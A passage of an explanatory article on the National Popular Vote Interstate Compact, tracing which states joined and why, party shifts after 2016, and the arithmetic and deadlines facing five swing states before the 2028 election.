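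California joined the compact because it had a new governor. Jerry Brown, a Democrat, took office in January 2011 and signed the bill that August, adding 55 electoral votes, the largest single addition to the compact. Support in the legislature had changed little. The bill received 23 yes votes in the Senate in both 2006 and 2011, and its yes votes in the Assembly rose from 48 to 52.

Vermont followed a similar course. Governor Jim Douglas vetoed the bill in May 2008, and the legislature had already decided not to return that year to consider overrides, according to Ballot Access News' *Vermont Governor Vetoes National Popular Vote Plan Bill* (2008). Vermont joined in 2011 under Governor Peter Shumlin. In Rhode Island, Governor Donald Carcieri also vetoed the bill in 2008, calling it an attempt to "eviscerate the Electoral College", as quoted in FairVote's *State's electoral votes may end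 up playing hard to get*. The state's House of Representatives rejected the bill 45–28 the next year, so the campaign had to win back legislators as well as wait for a more supportive governor. A new governor took office in 2011, but the state did not join until 2013.

### Republican votes in New York

New York provided the best evidence that the compact had support from both parties. In March 2014 the state Senate passed the bill 57–4, with Republicans voting 27–2 in favour and Democrats 30–2. The Senate sponsor, Joseph Griffo, was a Republican, and five Republican Assembly members had introduced New York's first version in 2006.

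The Senate had already passed the bill in 2010, when Democrats controlled it, and in 2011, when Republicans did. Both times the Democratic Assembly failed to vote on it. The Assembly first approved the bill in June 2013, by 100–40. It passed the bill again in March 2014, by 102–33, with Republicans voting 21 to 18 in favor. Most of New York's Republicans in each chamber supported the compact, but they were less united than the Senate vote alone suggests.

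New York Republicans had an obvious motive to support the compact. No Republican presidential candidate had carried the state since 1984, so under winner-take-all, Republican votes there had won the party no electoral votes since then. In a national count, those votes would add to the party's total. Griffo himself argued that candidates took New York for granted while they fought over a few battleground states. Governor Andrew Cuomo's office noted that the state came last in presidential campaign spending despite having over 13 million eligible voters.

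New York's membership was at first temporary. Under the 2014 law, it would have expired on December 31, 2018, unless states with a majority of electoral votes had enacted the compact by then, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S5478* (2015). The law took effect immediately. Its reference to adoption by "two or more states" only determined when an election official had to notify the office that maintains the state's legal database. On November 7, 2016, the day before that year's presidential election, Cuomo signed a bill removing the expiry date, so Trump's victory cannot have prompted it.

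The expiry date was a risk. Connecticut joined in May 2018 and brought the total to 172 electoral votes. If New York had let its law lapse at the end of that year, the total would have fallen to 143, and the campaign would have had to persuade New York to pass the law again to get back to 172.

### The Oklahoma Senate

Oklahoma's Senate passed the bill 28 to 18 on February 12, 2014, according to the official roll call in the Oklahoma State Senate's *Senate Bill 906* (2014). No Democratic presidential candidate had carried Oklahoma since 1964, and the Republican Mitt Romney had won all 77 of its counties in 2012, according to ThinkProgress' *Oklahoma Senate endorses plan to effectively abolish the Electoral College*. If a state this Republican joined, it would be hard to call the compact a Democratic project.

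The 28 supporters were 16 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 18 opponents were Republicans, according to Muskogee Politico's *Legislative fools* (2014). So most of the Republicans who voted opposed the bill, and it passed because every Democrat who voted supported it.

Within five days, at least three of the sixteen Republicans who had voted yes recanted. Lobbyists had won senators over by making them angry that presidential candidates ignored Oklahoma, and some had promised their votes early, according to *Mike Mazzei voted for the National Popular Vote Compact* (2026), a post on BatesLine, a blog that opposes the compact. Josh Brecheen, one of those who recanted, said he had voted yes because he had agreed to, and "a man keeps his word even when it hurts" (quoted in Bates, 2014, *Allen, Brecheen recant National Popular Vote support*). The bill died in a House committee, and supporters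 withdrew another attempt in February 2015. By then the Republican National Committee had voted unanimously against the idea, England noted.

### What joining cost

Joining cost a safe state almost nothing while the compact was dormant. The Los Angeles Times column *Gov. Can Help to Make Every Vote Count* urged Schwarzenegger to sign the bill on these grounds in 2006, calling it "a freebie" that required only a ballpoint pen. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2007) concluded that the state would need any computer programming, website or paperwork changes only if the compact took effect, and could cover them from existing resources. When O'Donnell proposed leaving the compact in 2009, the department found that this would not materially affect the state's finances either. Members still chose their electors by winner-take-all in 2008 and 2012.

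Even an active compact would take little from states like Maryland and New York, which had no campaign visits to lose. They would give up the certainty that their electors would vote for the candidate who carried the state, but only in elections held after the compact took effect, which might never happen.

The compact's condition protects a state from the consequences of acting alone, but it does not protect a politician whose party dislikes the bill. Oklahoma never joined, so its Senate's vote changed nothing. Yet in 2026 Mike Mazzei, one of the sixteen Republicans who had voted for the bill, was still defending himself online, writing, "I do not support the national popular vote and I never have."

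It is harder to tell whether the condition helped states enact the compact or only meant that enacting it had little immediate effect. None of the eleven adopted an unconditional pledge of the kind Read proposed in 1976. That fits the theory that states need assurance before they will commit, but the campaign never asked them for such a pledge, so we can't compare how they would have responded. Barve's argument in Maryland is the best direct evidence that the condition helped, but Shank used the same feature to argue for delay, and some governors vetoed the bill despite it.

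The condition seems to have helped mainly where legislators already liked the idea. Democrats controlled both the legislature and the executive in nine of the eleven members when they joined, all but Hawaii and New York, according to Ballotpedia's *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact*. Barack Obama won all eleven by about 15 percentage points or more in 2012, so none was a swing state.

A commitment that requires no immediate sacrifice can be weak, since a legislature may reconsider once its vote has consequences. So far all eleven states have remained members. Opponents introduced repeal bills in at least five of them, and none passed. This is only modestly reassuring, because states give up as little by staying in a dormant compact as they do by joining one.

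None of the eleven legislatures had to decide whether the compact would take effect. After New York joined, it was still 105 electoral votes short. In another eleven states, including Oklahoma, Michigan and North Carolina, the bill had passed one chamber since 2006 without becoming law. Those states together held 85 votes, so even if all those bills had become law, the compact would have had 250 votes, still 20 short.

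## 2014 to 2024: why growth slowed

The Congressional Research Service's *Electoral College Reform* (2014) noted that New York's entry in April 2014 renewed interest in the compact. Two days after New York joined, the statistician Nate Silver published *Why a Plan to Circumvent the Electoral College Is Probably Doomed* on FiveThirtyEight, the election-forecasting site he founded. Silver pointed out that every member was a blue (reliably Democratic) state, and that the remaining blue states did not have enough electoral votes to bring the compact to 270. Swing states were unlikely to join because the compact would reduce their influence, so it needed some red (reliably Republican) states.

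Silver had doubted the compact for years. In March 2009, when its members held 50 electoral votes, Salon's *We're not getting rid of the Electoral College just yet* reported that he saw little chance of success any time soon. Vikram Amar, who proposed the conditional pledge with his brother in 2001, came to the same view. "You need a big red state like Texas," he told Vice, according to Illinois Law.

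Over the next ten years the members' total rose by only 44 votes.

| Change | Date | Electoral votes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut joins | May 24, 2018 | 7 | 172 |
| Colorado joins | March 15, 2019 | 9 | 181 |
| Delaware joins | March 28, 2019 | 3 | 184 |
| New Mexico joins | April 3, 2019 | 5 | 189 |
| Oregon joins | June 12, 2019 | 7 | 196 |
| 2020 census | 2021 | −1 | 195 |
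| Minnesota joins | May 24, 2023 | 10 | 205 |
| Maine joins | April 16, 2024 | 4 | 209 |

The first eleven members joined within seven years, and the next seven took ten years, so the rate was a little less than half what it had been. The new members were also smaller, averaging 6 electoral votes against 15 for the first eleven. These two changes contributed about equally to the slowdown in electoral votes added. California and New York had already joined, and Republicans governed the two largest remaining states, Texas and Florida.

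The 2020 census reduced the members' total from 196 electoral votes to 195, although no state left the compact. California, Illinois and New York each lost one vote, while Colorado and Oregon each gained one. The change hardly mattered because the total was already far below the threshold.

Silver's arithmetic held up well. When Maine joined in 2024, the only states outside the compact that Joe Biden had won in 2020 were Virginia, New Hampshire and six swing states. Virginia and New Hampshire's 17 electoral votes would have brought the compact's total to 226. Adding Amar's big red state would still have left it just short of the 270 it needed, since Texas, with 40 votes, would have raised the total only to 266.

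### Republicans after 2016

Before the 2016 election, there was some reason to hope that Republican-leaning states would join the compact. Early that year, the Republican-controlled Arizona House of Representatives passed the bill 40–16. The chamber had only 24 Democrats, so at least 16 Republicans voted yes. The bill then died in a state Senate committee. Republican-led committees in Georgia and Missouri had also backed the compact, with unanimous votes.

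In 2016, Trump won the presidency while losing the popular vote. In 2011, 54% of Republicans had favoured amending the Constitution to elect the president by popular vote. Three weeks after the election, only 19% did, according to Gallup (2016), which counted independents who lean Republican as Republicans. Support among all adults fell to 49%, the first time in 49 years of polling on the question that Gallup had found less than half in favour. Gallup suggested that Republicans knew Trump would not have won without the Electoral College.

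That is probably right, but the 2000 election did not have the same effect. Gallup found support for an amendment at around 60% just after Bush won with fewer votes than Gore, and 49% of Republicans still favoured one in October 2004. By the end of 2016, however, Republicans had lost the popular vote in two of their last three presidential victories, so they had more reason to see the Electoral College as a lasting advantage.

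Silver's later analysis gives little support to that belief, though legislators tend to act on the elections they remember. He examined every election from 1864 to 2016 and found almost no relationship between which party had the Electoral College advantage in one election and which party had it in the next.

Republican support for a popular vote has since mostly recovered. Pew Research Center's 2022 survey found that 42% of Republicans supported one, up from 27% after the 2016 election, according to NPR Illinois (2022). The 27% and Gallup's 19% come from different polls taken at about the same time, so the direction of change is more reliable than any single figure. Napolitan News Service's *Should We Drop The Electoral College?* (2026) found Republicans almost evenly divided in April 2026, with 46% in favour and 47% against.

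Among all adults, 63% prefer a popular vote and 35% the present system, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans favor big changes to the political system* (2026). Pew published these figures in July 2026 but collected them in August and September 2024, before Trump won the popular vote as well as the presidency. In an *Economist*/YouGov poll from November 2026, registered voters preferred a popular vote by 51% to 28% (Walker, *Most US Voters Want a Popular Vote Model for Picking Future Presidents*, 2026). Another 21% were unsure, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that support has fallen. Among those with an opinion, about 65% wanted a popular vote, almost the same share as in Pew's survey.

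The compact itself is much less popular. In May 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether their state should agree to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote even if that candidate lost the state. Support was 35% and opposition 42%, close to the 35% and 46% found in 2022.

Republican politicians have not moved back toward support as their voters have. No chamber with a Republican majority has passed the bill since Arizona's in 2016. Every governor who has signed it is a Democrat, and according to Ballotpedia, Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all seven states that joined between 2018 and 2024 at the time they joined.

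### What changed among Democrats

The 2016 election also made Democrats more supportive of the compact. In 2013, the Democratic-controlled Minnesota and Maine Houses rejected the bill, by 71–62 and 85–60 respectively. Connecticut, Delaware and Oregon had Democratic trifectas since at least 2013, but none of them joined until after Trump's victory.

The compact gained hardly any legislative votes in most of the five states that joined in 2018 and 2019. The lower houses of all five had already passed the bill about ten years earlier, by similar margins.

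| State | House vote, 2009–10 session | House vote on joining | Senate vote on joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 76–69 | 77–73 | 21–14 |
| Colorado | 34–29 | 34–29 | 19–16 |
| Delaware | 23–11 | 24–17 | 14–7 |
| New Mexico | 41–27 | 41–27 | 25–16 |
| Oregon | 39–19 | 37–22 | 17–12 |

The first time the lower houses passed the bill, none of the five senates held a final vote. In Connecticut, Colorado and Delaware it never came up on the Senate floor, and in New Mexico and Oregon it died in committee. Oregon's House passed it again in 2013, 2015 and 2017, and each time it died in the Senate. So for much of the decade, the compact had enough support in the lower house but too few senators willing to take it up. Legislators could easily delay a bill that would have no effect for years, but the 2016 result gave Democratic leaders a reason to act.

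Elections removed other obstacles. In January 2019, a Democratic governor replaced a Republican in New Mexico, and Democrats took control of the Colorado Senate. Four states joined the compact that year, all between March and June.

The votes were close and mostly followed party lines, unlike New York's 57–4 vote in 2014. In Colorado, every Republican legislator who voted opposed the bill, as did six House Democrats. Minnesota joined in 2023, when Democrats held its Senate by one seat. They put the compact into an omnibus bill, which combines many measures in one vote, and the Senate gave the bill final approval 34–31.

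The vote was closest in Maine. In 2019 its House voted against the compact 76–66, then for it 77–69, and then twice refused to enact it. In 2024 the House enacted it 73–72, and Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, let the bill become law without her signature.

### Nevada's veto and its lapsed amendment

Nevada started out like the five states that joined in 2018 and 2019. Its Assembly passed the bill 27–14 in 2009, but the bill died in a Senate committee. In 2019, when Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, the legislature approved the compact, 23–17 in the Assembly and 12–8 in the Senate, but Governor Steve Sisolak vetoed it on May 30. Sisolak is the only Democrat among the five governors who have vetoed the bill.

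Sisolak wrote that the compact would "diminish the role of smaller states like Nevada in national electoral contests". Like Schwarzenegger and Lingle before him, he also objected that it could force his state's electors to back a candidate the state had rejected. The veto pleased the compact's opponents, including von Spakovsky and Williamson (2019). In *Maine and Nevada Show Why the Electoral College Helps Small States*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, they argued that under a national vote, candidates would campaign in the big cities of the largest states and that Maine and Nevada "wouldn't even make the list of campaign stops".

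Nevada's status as a swing state is a better explanation for the veto than its small size, because it gave Nevada more to lose. Delaware, with three electoral votes, and New Mexico, with five, had joined only weeks earlier, and Hawaii, Vermont and Rhode Island were already members, but none of them was a swing state.

Supporters then tried to write the compact into Nevada's constitution. A Republican, Joe Lombardo, had succeeded Sisolak as governor in January 2023, and the governor cannot veto a constitutional amendment. An amendment must pass the legislature in two successive sessions and then win a statewide vote. The Assembly approved this one 27–14 in April 2023, and the Senate approved it 12–9 in May. If the legislature had passed it again in 2025, voters would have decided the question in November 2026.

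The Nevada amendment lapsed because it did not pass a second time, although Democrats still controlled both chambers. One possible reason is that Democrats had no new grievance, since Trump had won both the national popular vote and Nevada in November 2024. Another is that legislators could vote for the amendment in 2023 without committing to anything, because two more steps remained, whereas a second approval would have sent it directly to the voters. We can't tell from the votes alone which reason mattered more.

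### Colorado's voters decide

In Colorado, opponents of the compact used the state's referendum process, which lets citizens petition for a public vote on a new law. Rose Pugliese, a county commissioner, and Don Wilson, a small-town mayor, filed the measure on March 15, 2019, the day Governor Jared Polis signed the bill. It appeared on the ballot in November 2020 as Proposition 113, and voters upheld the law by 1,644,716 votes to 1,498,500, or 52.3% to 47.7%. If they had rejected it, the compact members' total would have fallen from 196 electoral votes to 187.

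Colorado's 2020 referendum is the only time a state's voters have decided whether to join the compact, and it is better evidence of support than any poll. The compact won a slightly smaller share of the vote than Biden, who carried Colorado the same day with about 55%. Pew Research Center found in 2020 that 58% of adults nationwide wanted to amend the Constitution to elect the president by popular vote. The compact's share in Colorado was lower than that, even though the state is more Democratic than the country as a whole.

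Voters also split largely along party lines. Every county Trump carried voted against the compact, and all but two of the counties Biden carried voted for it. Polls that October found between 8% and 23% of voters undecided, which suggests that many people had no firm opinion on the compact and may have followed their party.

Supporters have never added a member state by ballot initiative. They began collecting signatures for initiatives in Maine, Arizona and Missouri between 2016 and 2018, but did not gather enough in any of the three states. In Michigan, the sponsors of an initiative planned for 2024 submitted no signatures.

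Opponents have had no more success in getting states to leave. Repeal bills failed in Connecticut and in several of the first eleven members. In Washington, opponents proposed an initiative to withdraw the state but submitted no signatures by the December 30, 2021 deadline. Democrats have controlled these legislatures for most of the time since their states joined. A member that came under full Republican control would be a better test of whether states stay, but none had by 2024.

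### Party, influence or the deciding votes

Silver attributed the slow growth to swing states, which he said would protect their influence. The compact's record after 2016 suggests another explanation, that Republicans oppose it because they think it would cost them elections. Legislatures may also be willing to pass a law that has no effect yet, but hesitant to supply the electoral votes that would bring it into force.

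The effects of swing-state status and party interest are hard to separate, because Republicans controlled at least part of the government in most states outside the compact, and that alone would have stopped the bill. States where the compact had serious support are more useful for separating them. By the end of 2024, at least one chamber had passed the bill in 14 of the states that were outside the compact when New York joined. The table sorts these 14 states by whether Democrats held a trifecta at any time from 2018 to 2024 and whether the state was one of the seven swing states of 2024.

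| States | Democratic trifecta | Swing state | Joined by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Maine, Minnesota, New Mexico, Oregon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Virginia | Yes | No | No |
| Michigan, Nevada | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arkansas, Oklahoma | No | No | No |
| Arizona, North Carolina | No | Yes | No |

Party control explains most of the table. No state joined without a Democratic trifecta, and seven of the eight non-swing states with one joined. In Arkansas, the House passed the bill in 2007 and again in 2009, by 56–43, while Democrats held the majority. Republicans won the legislature in 2012, and neither chamber has passed the bill since. Arkansas was never a swing state in these years, so it had no special influence to protect.

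But party control cannot explain why Michigan and Nevada stayed out, since Democrats had the power to join in both states and did not use it. In November 2022, Democrats won trifectas with tiny majorities in both Michigan and Minnesota. Minnesota joined the following May. Michigan's House had passed the bill 65–36 in 2008, but neither chamber voted on it during the two years of the trifecta. The most obvious relevant difference between the two states is that presidential candidates spend heavily in Michigan and mostly ignore Minnesota.

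Two states are a small sample. Nevada's legislators also voted for the compact twice, so a swing state's legislators may be persuadable even if its governor is harder to convince. Colorado was closely contested in 2008 and 2012 and joined only after Democrats had become strong there. It fits both explanations equally well, because a state that moves towards the Democrats loses its influence as a swing state and also becomes more likely to have a Democratic trifecta.

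Some of the slow growth came from ordinary delay in states that had no strong reason to refuse, and such a delay can last for years if the party in favour loses power. In 2020 Democrats had just won full control of Virginia's government, and Biden carried the state that November by ten percentage points. The House of Delegates passed the bill 51–46, but it died in a Senate committee. Democrats lost the governorship and the House in the next election, and Virginia did not join until 2026. Oregon's Senate had earlier blocked the bill four times in much the same way.

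Reluctance to supply the deciding votes cannot explain any of these refusals, because no state was pivotal between 2014 and 2024, meaning that none could have brought the compact to its activation threshold of 270 electoral votes by joining. Nevada would have brought the total to 195 in 2019, and to 215 if its amendment had succeeded. Virginia would have brought it to 209 in 2020, and Michigan to 224 at most. Even Texas, the largest state outside the compact, would have left it 21 votes short.

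There is little sign that legislators looked ahead and hesitated as the compact's electoral vote total climbed, even before their own state could be pivotal. More states joined in the spring of 2019, with the total approaching 200, than in the previous five years. But a legislator in Oregon or Delaware could still expect that the law would not govern the next election, and perhaps not the one after that. Legislators did not have to consider that their votes might soon change how the country elects its president until Democrats won control of five more swing states in November 2026.

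## 2026: Virginia joins and five swing states come into play

### Virginia

On April 13, 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the bill that made Virginia the compact's eighteenth state. Its 13 electoral votes raised the members' total from 209 to 222. The state Senate had passed the bill 21–19.

Democrats had regained their trifecta in the 2025 elections, after failing to pass the bill when they last held one. Lopez (2026), in *Virginia joins a national effort*, quotes Dan Helmer, a Democratic delegate, who said that joining had taken at least a decade and credited "a new generation of Democrats". Alyssa Cass, a strategist for the campaign, told Lopez that the compact was on the "5-yard line", though its members had 82% of the 270 electoral votes they needed.

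The remaining votes were also harder to get. With Virginia in, the compact included every state that the Democrat Kamala Harris had carried in 2024 except New Hampshire, which has 4 electoral votes. The other 44 votes it needed had to come from states that had voted for Trump, and Silver had predicted in 2014 that the swing states among them would refuse.

### Five new trifectas

*Could We Actually Elect the President by National Popular Vote in 2028?*, a March article by the political writer Chris Bowers in the newsletter Wolves and Sheep, named Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin as the best prospects for joining the compact. Bowers thought the compact was unlikely to take effect in time for the 2028 election. Democrats did not have full control of any of the five state governments, and they would need it in Pennsylvania, Michigan and at least two of the other three.

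On November 3, Democrats won control of all five state governments, as National Popular Vote (2026) announced the next day. The new governments can start passing laws in January 2027. The table shows what Democrats lacked in each state before the election and the furthest the compact has advanced there.

| State | Electoral votes | What Democrats gained | Furthest the bill has got |
|---|---|---|---|
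| Pennsylvania | 19 | Senate | Informational hearing, 2025 |
| Michigan | 15 | House | Passed the House, 2008 |
| Arizona | 11 | Both chambers | Passed the House, 2016 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | Both chambers | Never passed a chamber |
| Nevada | 6 | Governorship | Passed both chambers, 2019; vetoed |

The last column is a reason for caution. Pennsylvania would add the most electoral votes but has almost no history with the bill. Most of the states that joined between 2018 and 2024 had passed it through at least one chamber years earlier, so many of their legislators already knew the arguments. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have to enact it in about eighteen months without that history.

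Observers have nonetheless become more hopeful. Rakich (2026), in *PA, other states could make the Electoral College irrelevant*, judged that the compact now had a realistic path to taking effect. Marc Elias, a Democratic election lawyer, agreed in December in *A national popular vote is within reach for 2028*. The compact's organisers held a media briefing in Manhattan on December 3. Kaback (2026), in *Is this the end of the Electoral College?*, called the subject one of the most talked-about in politics since the midterms.

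### Which states the compact needs

The compact needs 48 more electoral votes to reach 270, and the five states have 61. If no other state joins, it needs Pennsylvania, Michigan and at least two of the other three. The 13 extra votes mean it could reach 270 without any one of Arizona, Wisconsin or Nevada, but not without two of them. Without Michigan, the other four states would bring the total to only 268, and without Pennsylvania, to 264.

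| States that join | Votes added | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada | 50 | 272 |
| Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona, Nevada | 51 | 273 |
| Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona, Wisconsin | 55 | 277 |
| All five | 61 | 283 |

The smallest of these combinations would give the compact 272 votes, so it would fall below 270 if any member left before July 20. Losing even Vermont, which has 3 votes, would reduce the total to 269. Supporters therefore have a reason to want the fifth state even after the fourth has joined.

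### Which state would cast the deciding vote

The percentages below show how often each of the five states would supply the deciding votes. They are an original calculation based only on electoral votes and do not predict what any state will do.

Suppose all five states join one after another, and all 120 possible orders are equally likely. In each order, exactly one state is pivotal, meaning that it brings the total to at least 270 electoral votes. Political scientists call the share of orders in which a state is pivotal its Shapley–Shubik index, after the two economists who proposed it in 1954.

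Arizona is pivotal only if it joins fourth, after Pennsylvania, Michigan and either Nevada or Wisconsin. Each of these two sets of three states can join in six orders, so Arizona is pivotal in 12 of the 120 possible orders, or 10%. The same reasoning gives 10% each for Nevada and Wisconsin.

Pennsylvania is pivotal if it joins fourth, after Michigan and two of the three smaller states, which happens in 18 of the 120 possible orders. It is also pivotal if it joins last, because the other four states cannot reach the threshold without it, and this happens in 24 orders. Its chance of being pivotal is therefore 42 in 120, or 35%, the same as Michigan's.

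Arizona has almost twice as many electoral votes as Nevada but is no more likely to be pivotal, because each can replace the other. For a similar reason, Michigan matters as much as Pennsylvania.

Legislatures will not join in random order, and a state can avoid being the one that activates the compact by joining early. If Pennsylvania joins first and the other four follow in random order, Michigan's chance of being that state rises to 50%, and the other three have about a 17% chance each. A governor who likes the compact but fears the blame for activating it therefore has a reason to sign early.

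### Alaska and New Hampshire

Two small states could change this arithmetic. Alaska, which has 3 electoral votes, elected a Democratic governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, with 50.8% of first-choice votes (Bickerton, 2026, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). In New Hampshire, which has 4, Democrats won both chambers of the legislature (Splaine, 2026, *Election flips balance of power in Concord*).

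If either Alaska or New Hampshire joined, the compact could take effect without Michigan, but it would still need Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania, Arizona, Wisconsin and Nevada together have 46 votes, and adding Alaska would make 49, or New Hampshire 50. The table shows the same calculation with each small state as a sixth possible member, with results rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| State | Five states only | With Alaska | With New Hampshire |
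|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 35% | 40% | 42% |
| Michigan | 35% | 20% | 22% |
| Arizona | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| Wisconsin | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Nevada | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| The sixth state | – | 5% | 7% |

With a sixth candidate state, Michigan could no longer block the compact by itself, which would strengthen Pennsylvania's position as the only state that could. If both Alaska and New Hampshire were willing to join, the compact could take effect without Pennsylvania, but only if Michigan and all the other candidate states joined, for a total of 271 electoral votes.

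Neither small state is a good prospect, though. No chamber in either has ever passed the bill. New Hampshire re-elected its Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, for another two years (Gopalakrishnan, Matherly and Williams, 2026, *Gov. Kelly Ayotte fends off Cinde Warmington, winning reelection*), so she will still be in office in July 2028. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. *Incoming Nevada Governor changes his mind on Electoral College reform* (Gooding, 2026) mistakenly counted New Hampshire as a sixth new Democratic trifecta.

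Alaska's new governor removes one possible obstacle, but the legislature would still have to pass the bill in a state that Trump carried in 2024. Wolf is more optimistic. *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact members and potential members*, a tracker for the elections newsletter The Downballot, lists 68 electoral votes as possible by 2028, including Alaska's.

### What the governors have said

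Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has supported a national popular vote since at least 2020, and after the election he said that "the national popular vote makes sense" (Riccardi and Bauer, 2026, *Electoral College changes possible after Dem wins*). But he has not promised to sign the compact. At an event in Washington on November 7, he promised only to work with lawmakers on "the right mechanism", as Gooding reported. He could keep that promise by pursuing a constitutional amendment instead, or by holding a long discussion.

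The clearest change is in Nevada, where the incoming governor, Aaron Ford, says he will sign a bill to join, according to Nevada Political Journal's *Governor-elect Aaron Ford backs legislation to end the Electoral College's role*. Steve Sisolak, the last Democratic governor, vetoed the same bill in 2019. Ford told a local television station that he didn't support the compact at first because he hadn't researched it enough. He now thinks the country should get rid of the Electoral College, citing what he called its "racist underpinnings" and the elections in which the popular vote winner lost.

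Ford's office soon made the promise sound less urgent. A spokesperson told Gooding that Ford supports the compact but is concentrating on the cost of living, and that "there will be a time to talk about presidential elections". Nevada's legislature has passed the bill before, so a governor willing to sign it may be enough for the state to join. But the legislature's leaders may not give the bill much time if the governor is not asking for it.

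In Arizona, Governor Katie Hobbs supported the compact in the past but has not said recently whether the new majorities should join. Her office did not answer a request for comment, according to NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026). She did, however, call the election a mandate for policies that Democrats had been trying to enact for decades (Fischer, 2026, *Hobbs says Ariz. voters endorsed Democratic policies in mandate*). She may be reluctant to join the compact, or she may only be putting other bills first.

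*America's swing states face a King Lear dilemma* (Rahmanan, 2026) reports that Wisconsin's incoming governor, David Crowley, has shown interest in the compact. Eleven days later, NPR named only Pennsylvania and Nevada as states whose governors were open to signing. That leaves no public position from the next governor of Michigan, one of the two states the compact probably cannot take effect without.

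### Influence and party

Rahmanan compares the governors of these states to King Lear, who gave away his kingdom but expected to keep a king's privileges. All five states hosted a large share of the 2024 campaign, and under a national vote a candidate would have no special reason to visit them. Shapiro disagrees, saying that Pennsylvania "can still play a massive role".

Under a national popular vote, Pennsylvania would still be important to campaigns, but much less so. It cast about 4.5% of the country's votes in 2024. Campaigns might still hold rallies in Philadelphia, where many voters live close together, but they would be unlikely to spend as heavily on the state as they did in 2024. Nevada, which cast just under 1% of the votes, would lose even more attention, because its small population would give candidates little reason to visit.

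Nevadans are already arguing about this. Schaus (2026), in *Choosing a president by popular vote would disenfranchise Nevadans*, warns of "massive unintended consequences" if the state gives up authority over its electoral votes. Kubushyn (2026), in *Nevadans tried to replace the Electoral College in 2019*, replies that equal votes respect the preferences of any state's voters better than a system that gives some states' voters more weight. The two are partly talking about different things, because an equal vote is fairer to Nevadans as individuals but does not replace the attention Nevada gets as a state.

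Supporters can reply that party loyalty now outweighs a swing state's interest in attracting candidates' attention. Eight in ten Democrats want the popular vote to decide the presidency, according to the Pew survey that Lopez cites, and Democratic politicians in swing states need those voters in primaries. Ben Wikler, a former chair of Wisconsin's Democratic Party, presented the loss of swing-state status as a benefit. In a *New York Times* article that National Popular Vote quotes, he wrote that the compact would make swing states "a thing of the past".

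The incentive is strongest for a governor with national ambitions. Riccardi and Bauer describe Shapiro as a likely contender for the 2028 Democratic nomination. Most of the party members who choose the nominee live outside Pennsylvania, and supporting the compact would please them. If Shapiro won the nomination, however, the state-by-state system might suit him better. If his popularity at home turned a narrow loss in Pennsylvania into a narrow win, he would gain 19 electoral votes, but the same few thousand extra votes would make little difference in a national count.

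The record only partly supports the party-loyalty argument, since Nevada and Michigan both stayed out under Democratic trifectas after 2016. A Michigan House committee approved the bill in 2023, but it went no further. Joining then would have been a political risk for Michigan's Democrats, and it would have brought the total to only about 220 electoral votes, with no prospect of using the compact in 2024. The swing states' votes would now be enough to put the compact into effect, so Michigan's Democrats could get a national popular vote by taking the same risk in 2027.

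The larger reward comes with a larger loss, because a swing state that supplies the last few votes gives up its campaign visits at the next election. NPR notes that leaders in each state will have to decide whether they want to be the tipping point. No legislature has faced that choice before, so the votes of the past twenty years are a weak guide to how these five will decide.

Democrats may also see a partisan reason not to pass the compact. They have just won full control of five swing states, and some may conclude that they can carry those states in 2028 under the existing rules. The compact would then look less valuable to them than it did after their defeat in 2016.

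### The deadline of July 20, 2028

From January 2027, the five states have about eighteen and a half months to join in time for the next election, but in practice several have less.

Nevada's legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. The next one begins in February 2027 and lasts 120 days, until about the end of May. If the legislature doesn't pass a bill by then, Nevada can join in time for the 2028 election only through a special session.

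Michigan's constitution delays new laws until 90 days after the year's session ends, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to put them into force sooner. Sessions usually end in December, so a bill that Democrats passed alone in the spring of 2028 would normally take effect in 2029, too late for the 2028 election. In practice, they need to pass it in 2027. In 2023, the legislature ended its session in mid-November so that a new date for the presidential primary would take effect in time. Arizona also makes most laws wait until 90 days after the session, which often runs into June.

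Opponents in Michigan and Arizona can also collect signatures to put a new law to the voters, as opponents did in Colorado in 2019. A successful petition suspends the law until the next general election, which for a law passed in 2027 would be in November 2028. If Arizona's law were suspended, the compact could still take effect as long as the other four states had joined. If Michigan's law were suspended, the other four states and the current members would have only 268 electoral votes, and the 2028 election would go ahead under the old rules. Supporters could ask a court to rule that such a petition cannot block a law on choosing electors, but the lawsuit would take time.

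Under these rules, 2027 matters most, and National Popular Vote aims to reach 270 electoral votes that year. Finishing early would also give states more time to prepare. Vikram Amar, who still supports the idea, told Gooding that states need more than a year or so to get the system working without major glitches. If the last state joined on July 19, 2028, officials would have 111 days until Election Day.

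A holdout can usually get better terms as a deadline nears, but the compact's members have little to offer. The states must enact substantially the same text, so Pennsylvania cannot demand a better version for itself, and the compact has no money to hand out. Any inducement would have to come from outside the compact, such as a promise from the Democratic Party to give a state an early place in its presidential primaries.

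The three smaller states also have some reason to wait for each other. If Pennsylvania and Michigan join, only two of the three have to follow, and the third gets a national popular vote without its officials having to appoint electors its own voters rejected. But once one of the three runs out of time to join, neither of the other two can stay out and still get a national popular vote. If Nevada's session ends without a bill, for example, the compact can take effect only if Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona and Wisconsin all join.

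If the compact is not in effect by July 20, 2028, the next presidential election it could govern is in 2032. By then the 2030 census will have changed the states' electoral votes, and Democrats may have lost some of the trifectas they have just won. Supporters can use that prospect to press a hesitant legislature. But its leaders can leave the bill in committee until the date has passed, as Virginia's did in 2020, so that no member has to vote against it.

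## The constitutional challenges the compact would face

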